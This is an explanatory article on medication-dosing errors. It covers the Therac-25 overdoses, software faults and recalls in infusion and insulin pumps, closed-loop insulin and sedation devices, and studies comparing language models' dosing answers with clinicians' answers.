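The first known victim, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician right after treatment that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. Her doctors had never seen an overdose of that size and at first attributed her reddened skin to her disease or a normal reaction to treatment.

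Operators had several reasons to trust the machine. One testified that her training had led her to believe its many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. Operators were also used to harmless interruptions. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days, and the operator's manual didn't explain the malfunction codes. The machine also displayed an underdose during a massive overdose, because the beam was too intense for the chambers that measured it. An operator who relied on the screen therefore had good reason to think the patient needed more radiation.

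AECL had less excuse. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem and suspected a faulty switch. They modified the switch mechanism and claimed this made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When staff at Yakima reported an earlier suspicious burn in January 1986, AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused it, and wrote that there had apparently been no similar injuries. After the first Tyler overdose, AECL's engineers suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. By then AECL knew about Hamilton, and the patient in Marietta had sued the company.

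Hospitals couldn't easily compare their experiences. US rules at the time required manufacturers, not hospitals, to report injuries. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical equipment in hospitals. The lack of reported accidents was therefore weak evidence that the machine was safe, but both AECL and its customers relied on that evidence.

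### Software faults in infusion pumps

The FDA raised similar concerns about drug delivery in its white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). In the previous five years it had received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, including more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times between 2005 and 2009, and American Medical News (2010) reports that 14 of these recalls were Class I, the FDA's most serious category.

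These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many infusions they came from, and a report doesn't prove that the pump was at fault. But the FDA found problems across manufacturers and types of pump, and concluded that many seemed to result from poor design and engineering. Software defects were among the most commonly reported problems.

One fault, called key bounce, caused a pump to record a digit twice when the user had pressed the key once. The result is the same as when a nurse hits the key twice by mistake. The pump's log might not show which had happened, so an investigator could easily blame the nurse for a fault in the pump.

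In 2023 the American company Insulet corrected a similar error in the Android app for its Omnipod 5, a closed-loop insulin pump (covered in the next section). The wearer can use the app to request an extra dose, or bolus. If the user typed a dose below 1 unit without a zero in front, the app dropped the decimal point. The FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* explains that ".2" became 2 units, ten times the intended dose, and ".20" could become 20 units, a hundred times the intended dose.

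The recall covered 28,919 devices in the US, with two reported injuries and no deaths. The app showed the wrong dose on the calculator and again on a confirmation screen, so users had two chances to notice it, and many people probably type the leading zero anyway. If the user confirmed the wrong dose, the pump delivered it. Insulet released a corrected version on December 7, 2023, and blocked older versions after December 20. Insulet's own handheld controllers ran an older version of the software and didn't have the problem, according to the company's *Medical Device Correction* (2023). The error therefore seems to have come in with a later version or with the move to customers' own phones.

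A similar error apparently turned up on iPhones. *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System*, a page on RecallCheck, which reproduces FDA records, lists a recall of the iPhone app dated May 23, 2025. According to another RecallCheck page, which seems to be the record of that recall, the app could fail to recognize a decimal separator, so that 0.1 unit became 1. The app had about 80,000 active users.

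### Pump recalls in 2025 and 2026

Several recent recalls involve software meant to prevent overdoses. In April 2025 ICU Medical, an American manufacturer, recalled 1,701 Plum Duo pumps because one sequence of steps could bypass the maximum-dose alert, according to RecallCheck's *ICU Medical Plum Duo*. A year later it issued a correction for the Plum Solo, which under certain conditions might start an infusion without warning the nurse that the dose was outside a soft limit. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) lists 13,613 pumps and gives the cause as a software design change. The company found both problems through its own testing, and Health Canada's *Plum Solo and Plum Duo Precision IV Pumps* confirms this for the later one.

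ICU Medical also had a problem with the software that hospitals use to write their drug libraries. *FDA recall Z-0966-2026* records that the software accepted drug concentration limits to only one decimal place instead of three. A hospital that wanted a limit of 0.025, for example, would have had to choose between 0.0 and 0.1, which is four times the intended limit.

A corrected version of a program can still have faults. In January 2025 the manufacturer Fresenius Kabi advised hospitals to install version 5.10 of the software for its Ivenix pump, because faults in earlier versions could lead to underdoses or overdoses, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Fresenius Kabi Issues Letter About High-Risk Issue With Infusion System Software* (2025). By March 2026 the company was correcting version 5.10.1 and all earlier versions, according to AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi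 Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026). One of the two new problems arose when someone entered a rate that was above the drug library's limit and had two leading zeros, such as 0010, which a nurse would read as 10. Pressing "OK" or "Back" could then trigger a fault, the FDA warned.

Pumps can also injure people by stopping when they should not. Some Tandem Mobi insulin pumps falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin until the user responded to the alarm. By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news report based on the FDA's announcement. The report doesn't attribute the false alarms to software. But an earlier recall of the same model did involve a software issue that made the pump report a working vibration motor as failed, according to Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall* (2026).

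### Wrong specification, wrong code and wrong input

A program can give the wrong dose because people specified the wrong behaviour, the code doesn't do what they specified, or someone gave it the wrong information. For each cause, it helps to ask whether a clinician doing the task by hand could have failed in the same way.

**Wrong specification.** A specification sets out what a program should do. In 1987 the FDA learned that if an operator entered a very low dose, the Therac-25 replaced it with a value from a stored table without alerting the operator. This looks like a deliberate but badly chosen default, though the surviving documents don't confirm that. The option to resume treatment by pressing "P" after a dose malfunction was certainly deliberate. After the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to remove the option, but the company only reduced the permitted retries from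 five to three.

Clinicians also follow bad instructions, such as a misprinted insulin protocol, but a nurse knows what insulin is for and may question the figure. It would be much stranger for a nurse who received an order for an unusually small dose to give a standard one without telling anyone.

Wrong code caused the Therac-25's counter fault and the Omnipod's missing decimal point. A clinician can easily make the Omnipod error by overlooking a faint decimal point. The Tyler error also has a human equivalent, when a doctor changes an order and the pharmacist prepares the old version while the nurse sets the pump for the new one. People skip safety checks too, but they do it when they are busy or interrupted, which a manager can at least anticipate. At Yakima, the Therac-25's counter made it skip a check on every 256th occasion, and nobody watching the machine could have predicted when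 it would happen.

**Correct code with the wrong input.** In the norepinephrine case described earlier, the pump ran at 0.3 mL an hour instead of 0.03. If someone had typed 0.3, the software worked correctly. Such errors seem to be common. MedDeviceGuide, an industry website, notes that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has repeatedly listed pump programming errors among the top hazards in medication safety. A clinician could make the same mistake when filling a syringe by hand, but preparing the dose sometimes provides a clue. A nurse who has to open ten vials for one patient may stop to reread the order, whereas typing a wrong number into a pump takes no more effort than typing the right one.

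These origins aren't always easy to tell apart. If nobody at Insulet had written down what the app should do with ".2", the specification was incomplete and the programmer only filled the gap badly. Investigators may also lack the evidence to tell. Leveson and Turner point out that investigators can always attribute a software error to a passing hardware fault unless the machine keeps a detailed log, and this is roughly what happened after the Hamilton overdose. The FDA warns in its recall records that the stated cause may change until the recall is closed. Counts of recalls by cause are therefore only a rough guide.

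A fixed program does its ten-thousandth calculation the same way as its first. Its faults are also easier to correct permanently than a person's. Once Hager could reproduce Malfunction 54, AECL could change the code in every machine, whereas a hospital cannot stop all its nurses from ever making a particular type of slip.

A fixed program cannot detect an implausible dose unless someone has written in a check for it. The Therac-25 had no check that treated 25,000 rads as suspicious. An FDA memorandum reported no apparent safeguard in the software against combinations of settings that would deliver excessive radiation. Human judgement is not a reliable substitute, since the operator in Tyler pressed "P" and the nurse at Vanderbilt injected a paralysing drug. A dose limit can work at any hour and stop errors that people miss, but only if someone chooses the right number and the code that enforces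 it works.

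## Devices that adjust a drug by themselves

An ordinary infusion pump runs at the rate someone has set, even if the patient's condition changes. A closed-loop device changes the rate itself, so it takes over part of the prescriber's job as well as the nurse's. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which is nonbinding guidance for manufacturers, divides such a device into a sensor, a control algorithm that turns readings into doses, and an actuator, such as a pump, that delivers the doses. Each dose affects later readings, so the patient is also part of the loop.

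### How an insulin pump works out a dose

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it every day. Too little insulin makes glucose rise and can lead within hours to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, while too much can lower glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures or death. They usually aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

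A closed-loop insulin pump supplies a steady background flow and adds to it or cuts it back. In a very simple version, the software would calculate each correction like this:

dose = (predicted glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor − active insulin

The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose. Active insulin is the part of earlier doses that hasn't acted yet. The software estimates it from the time since each dose. If the result is negative, the pump reduces or stops the background flow of insulin.

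Suppose the sensor reports every five minutes. It now reads 180 mg/dL, and glucose is rising by 1 mg/dL a minute. At that rate it will reach 210 in half an hour. The target is 110 and the correction factor is 50. Closing the gap of 100 takes 2 units of insulin, but 1.4 units are still active, which leaves 0.6. If the manufacturer has limited each step to 0.3 units, the pump delivers 0.3. Five minutes later the rise has slowed, the prediction is 195, and about 1.7 units are active. Closing the gap of 85 takes 1.7 units, so the pump adds nothing.

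The pump subtracts active insulin because insulin injected under the skin works over several hours. Without that subtraction and the limit, the pump would have given 2 units and then another 1.7 five minutes later, before the first dose had done much. Glucose might then have dropped far too low an hour or two later, and the pump could have stopped giving insulin but not removed what it had already given.

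Commercial devices use more elaborate rules. *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*, from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, describes how its pump software, Control-IQ+, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts insulin accordingly. With many devices, called "hybrid" systems, the wearer still has to tell the pump about meals, because food raises glucose faster than a correction can lower it.

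The FDA guidance suggests limiting the size of a dose, the total over time (including drug the body hasn't yet responded to), and how fast the dose can change. It also recommends a fallback mode for when the device detects a fault. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the device might warn the user and carry on at a preset rate. Tandem relied on a similar arrangement in one recall, when it told users to switch off Control-IQ+ and keep the pump running on their programmed settings, without automatic changes, according to the FDA. The cause was apparently a software fault that misread glucose trends across gaps in the sensor data, according to ItsRecalled, a website that copies FDA records.

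### What the trials found

In the 2019 iDCL trial, 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 or over, used either Control-IQ or a pump and sensor without closed-loop control for six months. *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review, reports that time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% without it. The closed-loop group also spent less time with low glucose, and every participant finished the trial.

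Later trials of Control-IQ found closely similar results. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, pooled seven randomized trials and found that time in range rose by 11.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97). The evidence on low glucose was weaker. During the day, people using the device spent 0.22 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL, a difference that could have been due to chance.

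Time in range is measured with the same kind of sensor that controls the pump, so if the sensor is wrong, the device can look successful while the patient's true glucose is off target. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two to three months, doesn't depend on the sensor. It fell by 0.38 percentage points more with Control-IQ than with standard treatment, so the improvement wasn't only in the sensor readings.

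The 2022 bionic pancreas trial compared another device, the iLet, with usual care, which was whatever treatment participants already used. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference review, reports that the trial followed 440 participants, 165 of them children or teenagers, for 13 weeks. At the start, 31% already used a hybrid closed-loop system, so this was a harder comparison than one against injections alone. HbA1c still fell by about 0.5 percentage points relative to usual care. Among adults using the iLet with standard rapid-acting insulins, 43% lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.5 points, compared with 17% in the usual care group.

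*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a 2025 meta-analysis, covers four trials and reports more time in range, with "minimal increases" in low glucose or adverse events. All four trials lasted 13 weeks, like the 2022 trial, and some may have reported on the same participants, so they may provide less independent confirmation than four separate trials would.

Severe low glucose, usually defined as an episode in which someone else has to help, is too rare for trials of this size to measure well. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* reports on a Control-IQ trial in 102 children aged 2 to 6. There were two severe episodes among the 68 children using the device and one among the other 34, which is the same rate. The device group also had one case of ketoacidosis. Its time in range rose from about 57% to 69%, while the other group's rose by one percentage point.

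Larger studies of everyday use have reassuring results but no proper comparison group. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* found fewer episodes of severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis over 12 months than historical rates would predict. Better sensors or more careful users could explain part of the difference. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* covers more than 9,000 people, whose readings were below 70 mg/dL only about 1% of the time. But it included only people who had used the system for 12 months in a row, which leaves out anyone who stopped early.

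The best count of severe lows comes from *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, which followed people using Loop, a system that combines a pump and sensor with free, open-source software. Researchers confirmed 51 severe lows in six months, or 18.7 per 100 person-years, and attributed one of them to Loop. For the three months before they joined, participants had reported a rate nearly ten times as high, 181 per 100 person-years. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since people may adopt a new system after an unusually bad spell. The researchers also had not confirmed the earlier episodes in the same way.

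Two trials published in 2025 extended the evidence to other patients. Tandem Diabetes Care (2026) describes a randomized trial in more than 300 people with type 2 diabetes. HbA1c fell by 0.9 points with Control-IQ+ and by 0.3 with existing treatment, and there were no cases of ketoacidosis. Another announcement from Tandem Diabetes Care describes a trial during pregnancy, when the target range is narrower. Women using Control-IQ spent about three more hours a day within that range, and outcomes for mothers and newborns were similar overall. Both summaries come from the manufacturer, though medical journals published the trials.

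None of these trials compared a device with a nurse. The control groups were mostly patients or parents managing insulin at home alongside their other daily tasks. The results support delegating the adjustments that patients make for themselves, but they don't show how a closed-loop pump would compare with a trained nurse following a hospital protocol.

### How the loop fails

Feedback corrects many errors, but it can't correct an error in the measurement itself. If a glucose sensor always reads 50 mg/dL too high, an insulin pump with a target of 110 will tend to hold the true level at 60, which is dangerously low, while the display shows 110. If the sensor reads 50 too low, the true level will settle near 160 and the display will still show about 110.

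In September 2024 the manufacturer Abbott was recalling some FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors that could give falsely high readings. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) reports two injuries and no deaths. In November 2025 Abbott warned customers about other sensors, which gave falsely low readings, and by January 7, 2026 it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The figures don't show how many of these people used a closed-loop pump. The FDA explains that people who believe a falsely low reading may eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin, so a person relying on a faulty sensor can make the same error as a pump.

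The pump counts the insulin it has pushed out, even if blocked or leaking tubing kept that insulin from reaching the body. If a dose leaks away, the rule above still subtracts it as active insulin and at first holds back the correction the patient needs. In 2026 Insulet recalled Omnipod 5 pods (the disposable part of its pump, which sticks to the skin) because of small tears in the internal tubing. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* lists 476 serious injuries and no deaths by April 17. Not all leaks set off an alarm, and the first sign might be that glucose didn't fall after extra insulin.

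A second fault, a tear just above the skin, affected about 7 million pods, roughly 8.5% of the Omnipod pods made in 2025. Insulet linked it to 24 reports of serious harm. The trials could hardly have revealed defects like these. The iDCL trial covered only 84 person-years across both groups, and it could only test the pumps and sensors that existed at the time.

Blockage alarms can also be false, as with the Tandem Mobi pumps described in the previous section. By November 2026, Tandem was removing some of those pumps and had sent new instructions to users of all the others, according to Newsroom America.

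Meals are harder for the device to correct than most other disturbances, because the meal dose is large and depends on what the wearer enters. Suppose a person who needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate enters a meal of 90 grams but then eats only 30. The pump will have given 9 units when 3 were needed, and the extra 6 could lower glucose by 300 mg/dL. If the background flow is 1 unit an hour, the pump would have to stop it for six hours to make up the difference. Most of the extra insulin would have acted by then, so the wearer needs to eat. If the wearer forgets to enter a meal, the pump reacts only after glucose has begun to rise, and glucose may stay high for some time.

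Unusual physiology can make the correction factor wrong. Illness, other drugs and the time of day all change how a person responds to insulin, and kidney failure slows its removal from the body. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* tested a system that needs no meal announcements in 26 people with type 2 diabetes on dialysis. Each used it for one period and standard insulin for another. Control with the device was worse than in most of the other trials, but glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 57% of the time, compared with 43% on standard insulin.

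A related trial, *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, recorded no severe episodes of low blood sugar. It recorded six device faults, four of them in pumps, but none of the six led to harm. One participant went to hospital with an abscess where the tube entered the skin.

A nurse beside the patient would have a good chance of noticing some of these failures but not others:

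| Failure | What the device does | What a nurse could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads too high | Gives too much insulin | Sweating, shaking or confusion; a finger-prick test gives a lower figure |
| Sensor reads too low | Withholds insulin | Little at first, unless the nurse does a finger-prick test |
| Leak at the skin | Counts lost insulin as delivered | Wet skin or adhesive, or the smell of insulin |
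| Leak inside the pod | Counts lost insulin as delivered | Nothing outside the pod, but glucose stays high after a correction |
| Announced meal not eaten | Gives the full meal dose, then cuts back | Food left on the tray |
| New illness or drug changes insulin needs | Adjusts after glucose moves | The diagnosis or new prescription, perhaps before glucose moves |

The nurse's advantage is mostly access to other information, such as the tray, the chart or a second measurement, and it depends on the nurse being there and looking. A sensor that reports every five minutes takes 288 readings a day, including overnight, and few nurses could check one patient nearly as often.

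The FDA guidance also warns that a closed-loop device can hide a patient's decline. If the device keeps raising the dose of a drug to support a patient's failing blood pressure, the monitor shows a normal pressure and no alarm sounds. Without the device, staff would have noticed the falling pressure or the need for a larger dose. The guidance therefore recommends displaying how much drug the device has given as well as the measurement it controls. It also warns that users may accept the machine's information without checking it, known as automation bias, and may lose skills when the device makes all the routine decisions.

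### Sedation, and the withdrawal of Sedasys

Unconsciousness is harder to measure than blood sugar in diabetes, because no sensor measures it directly. A closed-loop machine can instead use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and adjust the drug to keep a number calculated from it near a target. The FDA guidance notes that other drugs, movement and electrical surgical tools can disturb that signal. Anaesthetics also lower blood pressure. If a second closed loop controls blood pressure with another drug, each loop disturbs the other, so manufacturers have to test them together.

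Sedasys, from a division of Johnson & Johnson, was the machine that went furthest commercially, and it had a more modest task. It gave the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy (an examination of the gullet and stomach) while monitoring their vital signs. A nurse or doctor without specialist training in anaesthesia could operate it. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reports that it could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 to between $150 and $200 per procedure.

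An FDA advisory panel recommended approving Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted propofol sedation system, but only if the label required a three-person team to be present, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* describes how the FDA rejected the system anyway in 2010. The company appealed.

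The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's objections: too little safety data, limits on how well the machine measured oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and no ability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The society's members stood to lose work to Sedasys, so its view should be treated with some caution. But the last objection is serious, because too much propofol can turn light sedation into general anaesthesia and stop a patient's breathing. The machine could stop the drug, but someone in the room would have to keep the airway open.

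The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 for minimal-to-moderate sedation, and Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) describes the permitted patients as healthy people having routine procedures. The company withdrew it in March 2016, less than a year into a limited rollout (Gapinski, 2016). In a statement printed in Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, the company said only that it wanted to concentrate on "high growth and strategic" products. Engadget attributes the withdrawal to poor sales, and some of the slow adoption to the anaesthesiologists' campaign. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* also mentions anaesthesiologists' resistance, as well as a broader restructuring of the company's device business.

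None of these reasons involves wrong doses. Sedasys had a recall in the FDA's most serious class in 2015, but ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* gives the cause as disinfectants damaging the plastic of the control unit. The withdrawal therefore doesn't prove that automated sedation was dangerous, but the rollout was too short and limited to show that it was safe, because serious harm from light sedation in healthy patients should be rare whoever gives the drug.

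### Why insulin could be delegated

A sensor can measure glucose all day, and a controller can choose the next dose mostly from that one number. Regulators can also agree on what a good result is. A sedation machine, by contrast, has to keep the patient comfortable, breathing and responsive, and must combine several imperfect signals to assess whether it is succeeding.

Small doses make errors easier to correct. With the 0.3-unit limit in the worked example, one wrong step can lower glucose by about 15 mg/dL, so it would take three wrong steps in the same direction to fall from 110 to below 70. A single stray reading therefore does little damage, but a sensor that is always wrong in the same direction can be deadly. The large meal dose is an exception, and hybrid systems still depend on a person for it.

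Insulin pumps also have a reasonably safe fallback, if someone responds when the automation stops. Many pumps can return to a preset rate, and the wearer can use a syringe if the pump itself fails. Tandem tells Mobi users to keep a backup method ready in case that happens, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*. The wearer usually has hours to act, but someone who has stopped breathing under propofol needs a trained person who can act within minutes, and paying for that person removes much of the saving from automation.

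Devices that adjust a drug by themselves depend on frequent measurement, but evidence gathered at one frequency may not apply at another. The FDA guidance gives the example of a dosing table that clinicians tested with hourly adjustments. If a machine applies the same table every few minutes, it may add drug before the last change has taken effect, so the manufacturer has to examine the faster version separately. When measurement is less frequent, errors can last longer. If the blood test for a heparin drip comes back six hours after a change, a wrong rate can run for six hours before a nurse or a machine has any reason to correct it.

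## How often language models get doses wrong, compared with clinicians

An insulin pump works mainly from the patient's glucose level, and a new reading every few minutes shows whether the last dose was right. A language model usually gets a written description of a patient and answers once, with no later readings to correct it. Researchers have therefore tested models much as medical schools test students, by giving them written cases and comparing their answers with those of an expert panel. Only a few researchers have given clinicians the same cases.

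### How a language model arrives at a dose

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. Unless its developer has connected it to a calculator or a drug database, it produces the "500" in "500 mg" the same way it produces the words around it. Many newer models write out intermediate steps first, which helps with calculations, but they produce those steps the same way, and the steps can also be wrong.

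To answer a dosing question correctly, a model needs the right rule, correct arithmetic and the relevant facts about the patient, and it can fail at one of these while getting the others right. Suppose someone takes two caplets of Extra Strength Tylenol (1,000 mg of acetaminophen, also called paracetamol) at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m., and asks at 2 a.m. whether they can take two more. The American label allows two caplets every six hours and no more than six in 24 hours. Six hours have passed since the last dose, but the person has taken six caplets in the past 18 hours, so they should wait until 8 a.m.

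A model that applied the general adult maximum of 4,000 mg a day, instead of this product's 3,000 mg, would approve the dose even if its arithmetic were correct. A model that used the correct limit but restarted the count at midnight would also approve it. If the person had also taken a cold remedy containing acetaminophen at midnight, a model with the right rule and correct arithmetic could still wrongly approve the 8 a.m. dose, because it left the remedy out of the total or didn't check for other drugs. A reference table would prevent only the first of these errors.

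### Tests of dosing

Many of the errors in opioid conversion seem to come from wrong knowledge. When a patient changes from one opioid to another, a clinician multiplies the old daily dose by a conversion factor. Marton, Corpman and colleagues tested 13 commercial models on such conversions in *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. For a given pair of drugs, each model kept producing a similar wrong factor whatever the dose. For example, a model that used 2 instead of 1.5 to convert oxycodone to morphine would turn 20 mg into 40 mg instead of 30 mg, and 40 mg into 80 mg instead of 60 mg, which is a third too high in both cases.

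Whether an answer counts as an error depends on the scoring. The researchers used a tight range, 0.85 to 1.15 times the expected dose, and a broad one, 0.6 to 1.7 times. For an expected dose of 30 mg, the tight range is 25.5 to 34.5 mg and the broad one is 18 to 51 mg, so an answer of 40 mg fails the first and passes the second. Without help, the models generally did poorly by the tight standard. When the researchers added conversion tables and an explanation of units to the prompt, more than half of the models got a high proportion of morphine-equivalent conversions within the tight range. This is a simple fix that a hospital could build into its software.

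Supplying the rule helped less with over-the-counter painkillers. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced DoseBench, a set of 230 questions, most of them from Reddit, about whether an adult may take a dose of acetaminophen or ibuprofen. Two people marked each question yes, no or ambiguous, following the American product labels, and they agreed on 222. "Ambiguous" usually meant that a necessary fact was missing, as when someone asked about a second 500 mg of acetaminophen without saying when they had taken the first.

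The researchers asked eight models every question five times and took each model's most common answer. Accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%. Since the right answer to 114 of the questions was no, a program that always answered no would have scored 49.6%.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to how often a model approved prohibited doses. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini scored within about a point of each other on accuracy, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 14% of the prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini approved 48%. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen at once, twice a day. It had checked the daily total of 4,000 mg but not the limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose.

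Five of the eight models were fairly small and old, so the newest one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, is a better guide to current systems. Kousar and colleagues tried it with the question alone, with a checklist (look at the strength, earlier doses, timing and any missing information), with the label's dosing rules, and with both:

| What GPT-5.6-terra received | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognized |
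|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Label rules | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Label rules and checklist | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

GPT-5.6-terra approved as many prohibited doses with the label's rules in the prompt as without them, so ignorance of the rules can't be the whole explanation. The checklist cut these approvals by about two-thirds, but it also made the model answer "ambiguous" to questions that had a clear answer. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini overused that answer even more, so it approved no prohibited doses but got only 30.9% of the questions right.

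DoseBench is a strict test. It counts approving a slightly early dose and approving a double dose as the same error, and its 3,000 mg limit for Extra Strength Tylenol is lower than the general maximum, so a doctor might reasonably have approved some of the doses it prohibits. No pharmacists answered the same questions for comparison. The researchers also tested a fixed program that extracted drug names, doses and times from the text and applied the label's rules. It got 13 of the 38 questions it could process right and marked the other 192 as outside its abilities. The language models answered every question, and their stated confidence was only slightly higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

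Potassium leaves less room for dosing mistakes than either painkiller, because even a small error can cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Hospitals give potassium to patients whose blood level is too low. *Don’t stop the heart* tested GPT-5-chat, a version of the model OpenAI released in August 2025, on 20 cases written by a panel of clinicians. The model had to state the target level, the dose, the route, how often to repeat the blood test and what else to do. The researchers ran each case three times with the panel's written dosing principles and three times without.

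GPT-5-chat made 165 errors without the principles and 104 with them, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 65%. (These figures are consistent with 300 marked answers, from five clinical questions on each of 20 cases, run three times.) Dosing was one of the two categories with the most errors, with or without the principles. Every response expressed high confidence, though GPT-5-chat also rated at least three-quarters of the cases as highly complex.

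A separate group of 54 clinicians then reviewed the panel's recommended management and agreed with it, at least somewhat, in 66.8% of their evaluations. This figure is not comparable to GPT-5-chat's 65%, because the clinicians were judging someone else's answers while the model was producing its own. Their disagreement with the panel suggests that some of the model's "errors" were choices a practising clinician might have made. The 54 clinicians did not answer the questions themselves, so we don't know how they would have scored.

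A model that handles standard doses well can also make mistakes when the patient has a condition such as failing kidneys. For *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), researchers in Leipzig gave four chatbots the discharge medication of 100 older patients, who were on an average of 11 drugs each, and asked whether any dose needed changing. They asked in both English and German on two dates, which produced 1,600 answers.

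A pharmacist scored the answers out of 100%. ChatGPT did best, with a median of 76% in English, and Gemini did worst, with 43% in German. For three of the four chatbots, scores fell and the potential for harm rose as kidney function declined. The correlations between score and kidney function were fairly weak, from −0.22 to −0.36. One likely reason scores fell is that "no change" is usually the right answer when the kidneys are healthy, while a patient with failing kidneys may need several doses changed.

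Only 8 of the 21 available points were for the dose recommendation, and most of the others were for completeness and references, so these scores aren't the percentage of doses the chatbots got right. The prompt also left out the patient's weight and the reason for each drug, which a pharmacist could have looked up. More importantly, the chatbots date from October 2024, and current models may do much better.

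In an early test in autumn 2023, seven critical care pharmacists reviewed drug regimens that four models had written for seven intensive care patients. They found a potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16% of their reviews of GPT-4's regimens and 57% of their reviews of Claude-2's, according to *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025). The pharmacists often disagreed. At least one saw a life-threatening error in three of GPT-4's seven regimens, but only eight of the 21 reviews of those three regimens flagged one. The measured error rate therefore depends a good deal on who reviews the regimens.

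### Tools that look up their sources

Many doctors use a tool that searches the medical literature and writes its answer from what it finds. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should mainly reduce errors of knowledge. The model still has to read the source correctly, do the arithmetic and fit the result to the patient.

OpenEvidence, a free service for doctors, is one of the best-known tools. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations it gave in response to 150 prompts and could not confirm that any was fabricated. They did not check whether the cited papers supported the claims. Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison did, using questions about drug treatment. They found inaccuracies in both the tool's answers and its summaries of its sources, according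 to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin health librarians' blog. A doctor can catch an invented reference by searching for it, but a wrong summary of a real paper takes longer to catch because someone has to read the paper.

Other evaluations of OpenEvidence have reached opposite conclusions. *Daily News Clip* (2026), a press digest on the Connecticut Hospital Association's website, describes a preprint in which physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general language models on five measures, including accuracy. OpenEvidence supplied the more than 600 questions, which came from its own users. Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, suggested that the choice of questions may be one reason the studies disagree. Users may well bring a tool questions that it is good at answering.

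Doximity, a competitor of OpenEvidence, published its own comparison in October 2026. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports the company's claim that its new dose-checking tool outperformed general AI models, which it described as rife with errors. Because Doximity ran the comparison and makes the tool, the result is best treated as marketing until someone independent repeats it. The claim about general models is at least consistent with the studies above.

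### The same cases for doctors and models

NOHARM, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems), comes closer to a fair comparison with doctors. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They changed details so that nobody could identify the patients, then listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, for a total of 4,249.

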